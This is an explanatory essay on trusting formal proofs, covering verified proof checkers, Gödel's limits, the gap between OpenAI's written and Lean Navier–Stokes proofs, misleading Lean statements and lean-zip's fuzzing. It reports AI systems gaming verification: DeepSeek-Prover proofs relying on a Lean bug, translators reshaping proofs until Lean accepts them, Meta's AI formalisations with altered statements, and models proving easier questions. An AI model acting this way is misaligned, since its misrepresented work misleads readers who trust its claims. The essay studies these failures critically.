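Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a joint statement made in November by the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that supports Mathlib. They said that con-leche has a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof, and that this addresses concerns about Lean's logic. The guarantee is therefore broader than a proof that the program follows Lean's rules, which would offer little assurance if the rules were inconsistent.

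Proving the broader claim requires giving Lean's statements a meaning that doesn't depend on Lean's rules, and set theory can supply one. In Carneiro's interpretation of types as sets, ⊥ is the empty set. Suppose we can show that whenever the checker accepts e as having type t, the interpretation [e] is a member of the set [t]. Then the checker can never accept a proof p of ⊥, because [p] would have to be a member of the empty set.

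Soundness "relative to set theory" means that this argument assumes that the sets it uses exist. For Lean, these include the sets that inaccessible cardinals provide. Someone who doubts that such sets exist can still rely on part of the result. "The checker never accepts a proof of ⊥" is a Π₁ statement, because a computer can run the checker on any given file for any given number of steps. It is therefore true if the set theory that proves it is consistent.

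When the checker accepts another statement S, the argument shows that the set [S] has a member. We still have to show that this amounts to S as a set theorist would write it. Bresolin and Mamino do so for statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, by matching Lean's numbers with the sets that set theorists use as numbers. They have checked in Lean only the opposite direction of their result, which turns set-theoretic proofs into Lean proofs. Someone who formalised Carneiro's interpretation in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle for set theory, would obtain a verified checker for Lean there and could translate many Lean proofs into set theory for other programs to check.

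The joint statement mentions a second checker, con-ron, which also has a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used both checkers on the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Running both guards against mistakes that the soundness proofs don't cover, but only in parts that the two programs don't share.

### Why no such checker can vouch for its own logic

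Gödel's second incompleteness theorem explains why the proof has to assume something stronger than Lean. Let T be a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. Since we can encode formal proofs as numbers, T can express claims about its own proofs. Gödel constructed a sentence G that in effect states "T does not prove G". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that T proves G. Then some number encodes a proof of G, and T can confirm this by a finite calculation. So T also proves that G is false, which makes T inconsistent. Hence, if T is consistent, it does not prove G.
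2. Step 1 uses only arithmetic, so T can carry it out. T therefore proves "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G", which is the same as "if T is consistent, then G".
3. If T also proved "T is consistent", it would prove G. By step 1, T would then be inconsistent.

If a checker accepts every valid proof in T but never accepts a proof of ⊥, then T has no proof of ⊥, so T is consistent. A proof that the checker is sound is therefore also a proof that T is consistent, and such a proof cannot be carried out in T unless T is inconsistent.

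A separate axiom for each number of inaccessible cardinals is therefore too weak for Lean, but the single axiom that there are infinitely many is enough.

Lean can come close to proving its own consistency. Bresolin and Mamino use a construction by Benjamin Werner that builds models of set theory inside Lean. It represents a set as a tree whose branches lead to the trees of its members, and treats two trees as equal if every branch of each matches a branch of the other. With enough universes, these trees satisfy the axioms of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. Together with Carneiro's interpretation, this lets Lean prove the consistency of a version of itself limited to any fixed number of universes. Every Lean proof fits into one of these versions, but Lean can't prove in a single theorem that they are all consistent, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

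Gödel's argument also applies to constructive theories, since step 1 proves a negation by deriving a contradiction, which constructive logic allows. Heyting arithmetic, for example, has the same limit as Peano arithmetic.

The logician Dan Willard constructed consistent theories with weaker arithmetic that prove their own consistency, but they cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Nobody could do much mathematics in a checker for such a theory.

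### Earlier verified checkers

In 2006 John Harrison, the author of HOL Light, used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own core. He dealt with Gödel's limit in two ways. He added an axiom that provides a much larger set and proved that ordinary HOL Light is consistent. Without that axiom, he proved the consistency of a version of HOL Light that has no axiom of infinity. His model closely followed the OCaml source code, but the proof did not cover the code itself. The model also left out the rules for introducing definitions, the part that later failed in Isabelle.

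In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented Candle, which extends the guarantee to machine code. They rebuilt HOL Light in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. In HOL4, a relative of HOL Light, they proved that the machine code can output a theorem only if it follows by HOL Light's rules, including the rules for definitions. A separate theorem shows that everything provable by these rules is true, assuming there is a set theory large enough to interpret them. This assumption cannot be proved in HOL4, because its logic is essentially the same as HOL Light's.

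MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, includes a checker for a large part of Rocq's type theory. Matthieu Sozeau and his colleagues wrote the checker in Coq and in 2020 published a proof, also in Coq, that it accepts a term only if the term obeys the formal typing rules. They left out Coq's module system, among other features. They also had to assume that simplifying a well-typed term always terminates, because the checker simplifies terms as it runs and Coq accepts only programs that terminate. Coq could not prove this assumption, even though its logic is constructive, because the assumption implies that the type theory is consistent. To run the checker, they had Coq translate it into OCaml, and their original proof did not cover the translation or the OCaml compiler.

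Carneiro's Lean4Lean is also written in the language it checks. It can check all of Mathlib, taking 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official kernel. He has proved that parts of the program implement a formal description of Lean's rules. He wants to combine this with a proof that the rules are sound, which again requires inaccessible cardinals. In December Breitner mentioned a rumour that AI had completed the missing theory, but nobody had published it yet. Since the program runs as compiled Lean code, its users also depend on Lean's compiler.

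### What con-leche's users still have to trust

A soundness theorem for con-leche depends on the set theory it assumes. Users also have to trust the hardware, the compiler and the code that reads the proof file. If that code dropped a "not" from the statement of a theorem, con-leche would correctly check the wrong theorem. Users also have to trust the system that checked the soundness proof, and somebody has to read the soundness theorem to make sure that it rules out false proofs.

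A theorem about a program's definition does not automatically apply to the compiled file that the computer runs. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) gives an example of the risk. The paper uses Lean to prove that 23 is the smallest number of multiplications needed to multiply two 3 × 3 matrices, with 0s and 1s as entries and arithmetic modulo 2. Part of the proof relies on compiled checkers, which are 100 to 1,000 times as fast as calculation in the kernel. Lean finds these checkers by name and does not test whether they were compiled from the definitions in the proof. Lean accepted a proof of `False` when given a toy checker compiled from an outdated definition. The paper also describes a second proof that uses only the kernel, for readers who don't want to depend on compiled code.

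Testing can reduce the risk. *count-catcher* (2026) produces Lean theorems about how many solutions a logical formula has, and it too uses a compiled checker with a proof of correctness. Because the proof covers the checker's definitions and not the compiled program, the project also tested the program against a direct count on small formulas. It ran the program on more than twelve million certificates, some of them deliberately altered, and the program accepted only those with the right count. This is good evidence that the checker was compiled correctly, though tests on small formulas may miss a bug that appears only in large calculations.

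### A checker inside the Linux kernel

In November 2026 a study of a checker inside the Linux kernel showed how much can go wrong without a soundness proof. The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. Users can load small programs into it in a format called eBPF. The checker first analyses each program to make sure it cannot, for example, write outside its own memory.

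This analysis rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two blocks of data, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. If the first block takes u bytes, the second takes at most 800 − u, so they always fit. But Linux tracks the range of each number separately. It adds the upper limit of 800 for u to the upper limit of 800 for 800 − u, calculates that the second block might end at byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

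An earlier project, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), lets the user answer such a rejection with a proof. Linux writes down the conditions under which the program would do harm, and an outside solver looks for a proof that those conditions contradict each other. The proof for the buffer has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. A checker inside Linux has to examine the proof because the user may be an attacker.

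BCF's checker was about 5,000 lines of C with no proof of correctness. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs while formalising it. Some of its algebraic rules were wrong, and other bugs made Linux access memory out of bounds. For some kinds of step, the checker read the premises and then accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied. Even the legitimate proof about the buffer contains one of these unchecked steps. Cai and colleagues showed that an attacker could forge a certificate to get an unsafe program past the safety check.

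They first wrote a replacement, Keel, in Lean and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the conditions for harm are contradictory. Linux cannot run Lean programs, so they wrote a C version inside a formal model of a small part of C. They proved that this version implements the Lean program correctly, handles memory safely, and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent these proofs, because Keel checks only statements about numbers with a fixed number of bits. Each statement therefore covers finitely many cases, and Lean is far stronger than it needs to be to prove such a checker sound.

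The proof still depends on the formal model of C and on the description of the Linux functions that Keel calls. Users also have to trust the C compiler, the program that prints the model as real C code, and the part of Linux that writes down the conditions for harm.

Soundness alone does not make a checker useful, because one that rejects everything is also sound. Cai and colleagues therefore compared Keel with BCF's checker on 1,891 certificates. Keel accepted every certificate that BCF's checker accepted, and 16 valid ones that BCF's checker rejected. They also ran both on 64 million certificates produced by fuzzing, which generates unusual inputs to expose faults. Keel rejected the forged certificates and loaded the same real eBPF programs as BCF. It was also 1.3 times as fast overall.

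### Who checks the checker?

If people need a program to check a proof, they seem to need another program to check the first, and so on without end. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* concedes that having one computer check another's work "sounds worryingly circular". It answers that people have written versions of Lean's kernel in several programming languages, and de Moura (2025) likewise told an audience that they could use other checkers or write their own. As the disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed, using several checkers works better against honest mistakes than against deliberate exploits.

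A soundness theorem gives better protection against someone who wants to cheat. If the theorem is true and the compiled program does what its definition requires, con-leche will not accept a false proof, however many an attacker tries. People still need another system to check the soundness proof, but it is a single fixed proof that they can replay in as many checkers as they like before relying on it. This shortens the regress, because they no longer need an independent check of every future proof.

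The soundness proof could exploit a bug in the system that checks it, though an honest author is very unlikely to do this by accident. If an AI system wrote the proof, readers would have more reason to replay it in several checkers.

Running a checker on a proof of its own soundness adds much less assurance. An unsound checker might accept an invalid proof that it is sound, and an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. Harrison's proof is valuable mainly because the attempt could have failed and exposed a mistake, as Cai and colleagues' attempt to formalise BCF's checker did.

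None of these projects can prove consistency without any assumptions. Gödel's theorem rules that out for Peano arithmetic as well as for Lean. Proofs in journals have the same limitation, because they also rely on axioms that cannot prove their own consistency.

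## Navier–Stokes: a checked formal proof that did not match the written one

Even a checker without bugs establishes only that a formal proof proves a formal statement. Most people learn of a new theorem from a paper or an announcement, so somebody has to compare that with the formal version. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. They found that the formal proof, which Lean accepts, differs from the written proof that OpenAI released with it.

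### What OpenAI claimed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f and ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a motion that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its Millennium Prize problems in 2000. Its official text lists four alternatives, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. (A) and (B) say that smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts. (C) and (D) say that for some smooth starting motion and smooth force, no smooth solution lasts for all time. (A) and (C) concern a fluid that fills all of space, while (B) and (D) concern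 one whose motion repeats periodically in space.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal model had proved (C) and (D). About 10,000 agents running the model took 88 hours to find a force that drives a fluid from rest into an ever narrower and faster vortex, whose energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours writing and verifying a Lean version. OpenAI released the Lean code and a 166-page paper, and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

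Headlines about "the Navier–Stokes problem" already claimed more than this. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people use the phrase for the equations without an outside force, a case that (C) and (D) leave open. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a separate result, a breakdown without an outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reports that their proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

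### Where the two proofs differ

One difference concerns Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper, which is about the equation Nφ = F on a two-dimensional torus (a square with opposite edges joined). Here F is a given smooth function with average 0, and N is the derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the solution φ and its derivatives up to order m. The paper's bound uses the derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the bound in the closest Lean theorem uses them up to order m + 5.

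The paper's argument writes F as a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers, and keeps track of powers of 1 + |k|, ignoring constant factors:

- Since F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has size at most (1 + |k|)^−(m+4).
- Solving the equation multiplies it by at most 1 + |k|.
- Taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most (1 + |k|)^m.

The result is (1 + |k|)^−3. About r pairs lie at about distance r from the origin, so the total behaves like the sum of r · r^−3 = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets an exponent of −4 instead of −3.

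The paper's lemma is stronger because it assumes less about F, so the Lean theorem does not prove it. The written argument is short enough to check by hand, and it looks right. The weaker Lean version is evidently enough for the formal proof.

The other main example is inequality (10.19), which helps show that two solutions of the same problem must agree. It bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and neither bound obviously implies the other. The paper relies on a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms on the space L^(3/2). The Lean proof works in L² instead, where the fact it needs about these operators is much easier to prove. This was probably convenient, because a formal proof can't just cite a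 published theorem as a paper can, and has to include its proof unless the library already does.

Bastounis and colleagues say the comparison took careful manual work. They also asked GPT-6 Astra about these two passages, and it found each discrepancy in under four minutes.

They think such differences arise because an AI system that translates a proof usually keeps revising the translation until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this procedure rewards the system for keeping the original argument. In a small test, they gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that

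p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, although p(0) = 1. They asked for this argument in Lean. The model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. The theorem was true all along, but anyone who took Lean's verdict as approval of the original argument would have been wrong.

### Three comparisons that a checker does not make

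Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code reflects a solution, and that OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That reply explains the mismatch without disputing it, so the written proof still has to be judged by ordinary review.

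This review is slow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that in September mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but found it very hard to read. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, from the same month, describes the independent review as incomplete and the result as neither confirmed nor refuted. Hansen's opinion and OpenAI's reply came in the following weeks, and neither is a completed review of the 166 pages.

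Much of the confusion goes away if we separate three comparisons:

- **Statements.** Does the formal statement say what the informal claim says? This is statement fidelity.
- **Definitions.** Do the formal definitions of words such as "solution" and "smooth" agree with the usual ones?
- **Proofs.** Does the formal proof follow the written proof?

A checker makes none of these comparisons. It tests whether the formal proof proves the formal statement, and it takes the definitions as given.

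To believe (C), we need the formal statement and definitions to match the written ones, but the proofs can differ completely. The proofs have to match only if we want Lean's check to cover the written proof as well. A mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 with m + 4 derivatives, for instance, has to check the written argument, because no one has shown that Lean verified it. DeMillo and Lipton's fear that a false lemma will spread applies here, since a false lemma in a paper can mislead readers even if the formal proof avoids it.

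*Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) avoids this misunderstanding by stating that its formal proof does not check the written one, but follows some of its steps and departs from others. OpenAI's later work on Yang–Mills theory, a part of quantum physics, separated the two further. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the Lean formalisation corresponded to the problem. They endorsed the result in November, although they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

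### True statements that mislead

A formal statement can be true, and its proof valid, while it says something quite different from what a reader expects. Division by zero is a simple example. In Lean, division of real numbers has to return a value for every pair of inputs, and the library sets x/0 = 0. Lean therefore accepts this theorem:

```
theorem recip : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
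```

It reads "some real number has reciprocal 0", which is false in ordinary mathematics. A reader has to know about the convention, though it causes no contradiction, because laws such as (a/b) · b = a require b ≠ 0.

Lean's library has many such conventions. For example, it sets the integral of a function to 0 when the function has no finite integral, so if a fluid's energy were defined simply as an integral, a fluid with infinite energy would count as having zero energy. OpenAI's Lean version of (10.19) prevents this by requiring both that the functions are integrable and that their integrals are below a bound.

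Bastounis and colleagues give another example. Let n be the least natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But the library's function for least elements returns 0 when the set is empty, so in Lean n is 0 and r is 1, and Lean proves that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1 without raising an error.

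A hypothesis that nothing satisfies is just as misleading. Suppose we want a theorem about the numbers between 0 and 1 but declare x to be a natural number instead of a real one:

```
theorem small (x : ℕ) (h₁ : 0 < x) (h₂ : x < 1) : x = 100 := by omega
```

No natural number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the hypotheses contradict each other and any conclusion follows. Lean accepts the theorem, and would also accept it if the conclusion were x = 200. A tool cannot simply reject all contradictory hypotheses, because they are often intentional. Every proof of a negation, such as the proof that √2 is irrational, makes an assumption that turns out to be impossible.

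For a theorem like (C), the danger is a mistake in the definition of a solution. If the mistake made the definition impossible to satisfy, "no smooth solution exists" would be trivially true.

Omitting a condition can have the same effect. The documentation of OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the Lean repository, describes (C) as the existence of smooth starting data and forcing for which no global smooth solution with uniformly bounded kinetic energy exists. Taken literally, this is easy to prove, so a formal statement with the same omission would be worthless. Let the starting velocity at each point (x, y, z) be (sin y, 0, 0). This velocity is smooth but has infinite energy, so no solution that starts from it can have bounded energy at all times. Clay's text excludes this example by requiring the starting velocity and the force to die away rapidly at large distances. The documentation identifies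 the theorem as Clay's alternative (C), so it presumably omits the condition only for brevity.

### "There exists" in a constructive checker

Choosing a constructive checker adds another way to misread a theorem. Compare

```
∃ n, P n
¬ ∀ n, ¬ P n
```

The upper statement means that some n has property P, and the lower one means that it is false that no n has P. A lemma in Lean's library converts either statement into the other, but in Rocq or Agda without additional axioms, only a proof of the upper one guarantees a witness.

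Heyting arithmetic can prove that a sequence cannot fail to have a least value without proving that it has one, as the earlier example showed. Someone who writes up either result in English will probably write "the sequence has a least value". A reader who hears that a constructive checker accepted the proof might then expect a method for finding that value.

The same ambiguity affects (C). OpenAI's announcement describes a singularity that develops "in finite time", which suggests that the motion breaks down at a particular time. Alternative (C) states only that no smooth solution lasts for all time. A classical mathematician can use standard theory to derive the existence of a breakdown time from (C), but a constructivist could not expect to obtain the time from this denial alone.

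### Certificates that prove something else

In February 2026, before any of these announcements, Tao listed two ways in which an AI-generated Lean certificate can be "unsatisfactory or even worthless" if no Lean expert has supervised it. The proof may add axioms beyond the standard three or rely on malicious metaprogramming. The formal statement may also contain a subtle error that makes it provable on a technicality, which he considers a particular risk when an AI system also wrote the statement. His list, which he did not present as complete, rightly omits a mismatch between the formal and written proofs, because that does not affect whether the certificate proves the theorem.

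DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system for writing Lean proofs, provided an example of the first kind in 2025. In a discussion that began with Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), Niels Voss recalls that some of the proofs published with the system were invalid. They relied on a bug in an old version of Lean, in which a failed search command could silently fill the gap with `sorry`. An axiom audit would have caught these proofs.

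An audit does not detect altered statements. In spring 2026 Meta said that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the result. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and he could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the system had succeeded in algebraic geometry only where Mathlib already contained the result. Meta had tried to check that the translations were faithful, but other AI systems did most of the checking.

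These complaints come from individual users and concern particular books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole collection. But they are about the kind of work Lean cannot check. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, describes the same problem in ordinary mathematical questions, where a model replaces the question with an easier one and proves that instead. He gives no worked cases.

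Sometimes a formalisation is accurate but covers less than the claim it accompanies. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) mentions a series of results in probability where the Lean version covers only a special case and a later written proof covers a stronger statement. This need not mislead anyone if the authors say which part Lean checked.

### Fixing the statement in advance

The obvious remedy is for people to write the formal statement before an AI system starts on the proof. They put it in a short challenge file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean's comparator tool then works roughly as follows:

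1. It takes the challenge file, the submitted solution and a list of permitted axioms.
2. It builds the solution in a sandbox and exports the result.
3. It tests whether the theorem in the solution has exactly the same statement as the one in the challenge. It also compares every definition on which the statement depends, directly or indirectly.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and has Lean's kernel check the exported proof. The user can add another checker.

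Comparing the definitions matters because a solution could otherwise keep the theorem's wording but change its meaning. For example, if it redefined "smooth" so that no function was smooth, (C) would read the same but be trivial to prove.

The comparison is mechanical, so comparator would reject a solution that proves "not for all n, not P(n)" when the challenge asks for "there exists n such that P(n)". In Lean, the author can fix this by adding a one-line proof that the first statement implies the second. The strictness is useful because the tool does not have to determine which changes are harmless.

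Comparator cannot check whether the challenge file is right. Rute notes that a trusted party has to write the main statement. OpenAI's repository includes challenge files for its theorems, so an outsider can read a short file instead of the whole formalisation. But if the same AI system wrote the challenge and the proof, and nobody reads the challenge, a successful comparison shows only that the system was consistent with itself.

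This job is easier for a famous problem. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow distinguished a well-known conjecture from a "random" lemma in a preprint. Many people can help to formalise the conjecture and inspect the result in advance, as they did with Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. An average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version of a lemma from a preprint matches the written one. Chow suggested setting aside this harder problem, of which Lemma 8.6 is an example.

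### Can a program compare prose with Lean?

An AI system could also translate the formal version back into English for comparison with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would still have to check that translation. They are right, but the exercise can be useful anyway. A reader who knows no Lean might notice a missing condition in the English version, and GPT-6 Astra did find the discrepancies they asked it about. But Meta's experience is a warning against accepting an AI system's verdict that everything matches.

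They also argue that no program could translate all written mathematics faithfully. Their example generalises the one with x + y = n. An author defines n as the least natural number for which a given polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers, then uses n in a trivial theorem. To translate this faithfully, they say, a program must first determine whether such an n exists. They prove that no algorithm can do this for every polynomial, even with an oracle that solves the halting problem. More complicated definitions make the problem harder, so they conclude that faithful translation in general is "harder than any computational problem".

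The theorem is sound, but it applies only to a program that must always either produce a faithful translation or correctly report that none exists. A program could instead leave the existence of n for the author to prove, or report that it could not decide. Human translators also have no general method for deciding such questions, but Bastounis and colleagues still compared two particular proofs.

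### Testing a definition

Reading a formal definition is often not enough to tell whether it is right. A good test is to try to prove consequences that the correct definition should have. For example, an attempt to prove "No real number has reciprocal 0" would fail in Lean and reveal the convention about division. For a theorem with suspicious hypotheses, we can look for an example that satisfies them all.

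For periodic fluids, we could test the definition of a solution with the velocity

u = (e^(−4π²νt) · sin 2πy, 0, 0),

with constant pressure and no outside force. This describes layers of fluid that slide past one another and slow down because of viscosity. The term (u·∇)u vanishes, since the fluid moves in the x-direction and its velocity changes only in the y-direction. Both ∂u/∂t and νΔu equal −4π²νu, so the equations hold. If Lean could prove that this flow is not a solution, something would be wrong with the definition, and a theorem that no solution exists for some other force would mean little.

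The people who maintain collections of formal conjectures do a lot of this work. Joseph Myers argues in the discussion that a new definition needs enough supporting lemmas to justify its correctness, and can need more to be convenient for serious proofs. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection relied on over 4,000 lines of supporting files not yet in Mathlib. Yaël Dillies was writing lemmas for some of its harder definitions, such as planar graphs.

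A definition can pass a few tests and still be wrong. For example, one that demanded zero outside force would pass the test with sliding layers but be wrong for (C). Tests are most useful when they include cases that should fail as well as cases that should succeed. Proving that the new definition is equivalent to an established one is better still, though people then have to trust the established one. Program specifications need the same kind of testing, but often there is no established definition to compare them with.

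## A verified compression library in which testing still found two bugs

A compression library has an unusually simple specification: compressing data and then decompressing it should give back the original. In early 2026 an AI system wrote such a library in Lean, called lean-zip, and proved that it meets this specification. In April a weekend of automated testing still found two bugs, one in the library and one in the runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses.

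### What the theorem covers

lean-zip began as an experiment by Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO. As de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes it, Claude converted zlib, a widely used C library, to Lean with little human guidance and no special training in theorem proving. It wrote a readable version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. A faster version, with a proof that it agrees with the readable one, was still in progress. In simplified notation, the main theorem says that for all data and every compression level,

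```
size data < 2^30  →  decompress (compress data level) = ok data
```

So compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data. De Moura says the size limit is a by-product of the proof, in which Claude gave the computation a fixed number of steps, called "fuel". In slides Lean (2026) published in June, the caller chooses the limit instead.

In March, de Moura had summed up the result in a set of slides, *Lean* (2026), as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The size limit alone makes that too strong. More seriously, the theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed. It doesn't establish what the decompressor does with a damaged or malicious file, which anyone could give it. It also doesn't imply that the compressed output is in zlib's format or smaller than the input, since two functions that return their input unchanged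 would also satisfy the equation. The evidence for the format comes partly from zlib's tests.

Users also need to know which functions the theorem is about. In March, the README for kim-em's *lean-zip* described the package as Lean bindings for zlib, meaning functions that call the C library. The README's examples called `Zlib.compress`, while the theorem is about `ZlibEncode.compress`.

### The April fuzz test

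Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the kernel bug behind the Collatz disproof, describes the test in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!). Before asking Claude to attack a copy of lean-zip, Gopinathan removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to C code, because Claude might give up early if it knew the code was verified.

Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on compression, decompression and the code that unpacks ZIP and tar archives. It also wrote 48 files by hand to imitate known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 executions, four inputs caused crashes, which exposed the two bugs.

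The bug in lean-zip was in its archive reader. A ZIP file's header states the size of each compressed file inside it. lean-zip used Lean to try to read that many bytes without first comparing the number with the size of the ZIP file. A 156-byte ZIP file with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could therefore make the program run out of memory and crash. Attackers can use such a crash for a denial of service. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first.

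The other bug was an arithmetic error in the runtime. To read n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory, but it calculated the sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to 0 at 2⁶⁴. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, it therefore reserved only 23 bytes. It then read the file as if there were room for n bytes, overwriting the memory after those 23. Attackers can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program. A 156-byte ZIP file was again enough to trigger the bug.

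Lean's developers released a fix on 14 April. According to the release notes for Lean 4.29.1 (2026), the runtime now reports that it is out of memory. So the malicious ZIP file would presumably still stop lean-zip, unless someone also repaired the archive reader.

### Why the theorem survives

Neither bug refutes the theorem, because neither provides data smaller than a gigabyte that fails to survive compression and decompression unchanged. Gopinathan wrote that only verified code remained in the stripped copy, but later in the same post explained that the archive reader had no theorems even in the original, so its users were trusting unproved code. The overflow was in the Lean runtime, which is part of the trusted base of every compiled Lean program, so no theorem about lean-zip's own functions could have exposed it. Ruling it out would take a proof that covers the machine code, as Candle's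 does.

A failed round trip on a real computer might not refute the theorem, because compiled code can behave differently from its logical definition, as happened with the string function behind the joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits reports that Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the bug report, and removed the mismatch between the function's compiled code and its definition five days after the report.

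The fuzzers found no memory errors in the code that Lean generated from lean-zip. Gopinathan credits verification for this and compares the result with a 2011 study that tested C compilers and found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. The comparison slightly overstates what lean-zip's proofs contributed, because the round-trip theorem does not cover memory errors and Lean's type system already prevents many of them in programs without proofs. To measure the proofs' contribution, one would have to fuzz an unverified Lean library too, or look for wrong output instead of crashes.

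### Was it a bug in verified code?

Many readers thought the post's title was unfair. In the Hacker News discussion *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), a user called ctmnt objected that Gopinathan had found no errors in the proven code, and davesque pointed out that the test had not really examined what the theorem claims. But people run whole programs, and an attacker who takes over someone's computer does the same harm whether or not the bug was in the proven code.

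Another commenter, crvdgc, pointed out that the title's accuracy depends on what "this program" means. If it means only the compression functions, nobody found a bug in it. If it also includes the archive reader and the runtime, nobody proved all of it correct in Lean. So "a bug in verified code" is wrong, but "a bug in a program advertised as verified" is fair. The advertising is partly to blame, since de Moura's slides said that Claude had proved "the code" correct.

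The archive reader was also a risky part to leave unverified. As the commenter lmm remarked, reading binary file formats is notoriously dangerous, and an archive reader often handles files from strangers. lean-zip's README is more useful here than the word "verified" because it lists specific risks: decompression in streaming mode has no output limit, and a local attacker could swap a directory for a link while lean-zip is unpacking an archive.

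### The program has to run, but the proof does not

Since the round-trip theorem is a Π₁ statement, a classical proof of it is as useful to lean-zip's users as a constructive one. But the functions themselves must be defined constructively, because a computer has to run them.

De Moura's slides use a function that adds up the numbers from 0 to n. A version of it is:

```
def total (n : Nat) : Nat :=
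  if n = 0 then 0 else total (n - 1) + n
```

The theorem is that 2 · total(n) = n(n + 1). De Moura proves it by induction, but a classical mathematician might argue by contradiction. Suppose that the equation fails for some n, and take the least such n. It isn't 0, because both sides are then 0. So the equation holds for n − 1, and

2 · total(n) = 2 · total(n − 1) + 2n = (n − 1)n + 2n = n(n + 1),

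which is a contradiction. If someone wrote this proof in Lean with excluded middle, an axiom audit would list `Classical.choice`. The compiled function would be exactly the same, and total(100) would still return 5050.

Suppose a function returns 1 if the Collatz conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. Excluded middle guarantees that the function has a value, and we can prove that the value is at most 1. But Lean has no procedure for testing the condition, so the definition must be marked `noncomputable`, and Lean can't compile it into executable code. For programs, the constructivist's demand for a method therefore applies to the function, while a proof about the function can still use excluded middle.

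The theorem about `total` also lets a programmer replace the slow function with the formula n(n + 1)/2. More generally, De Moura recommends writing a slow program that is obviously right, then having an AI system write a fast one and prove that the two agree.

lean-zip inspired ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), whose author wrote a decompressor in Lean for another format, Zstandard. AI systems took about 20 minutes to prove that its decoding tables have the right structure, for example that for each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there. They did have to rewrite the code that builds the tables, because Lean's tools handle step-by-step code less well. The finished decompressor is ten times slower than the standard one. The author also tried to prove fast assembly code equivalent to Lean functions, using a formal model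 of the processor, which would remove Lean's compiler from the trusted base for those functions. This worked only for tiny ones.

### Two projects that say where their proofs stop

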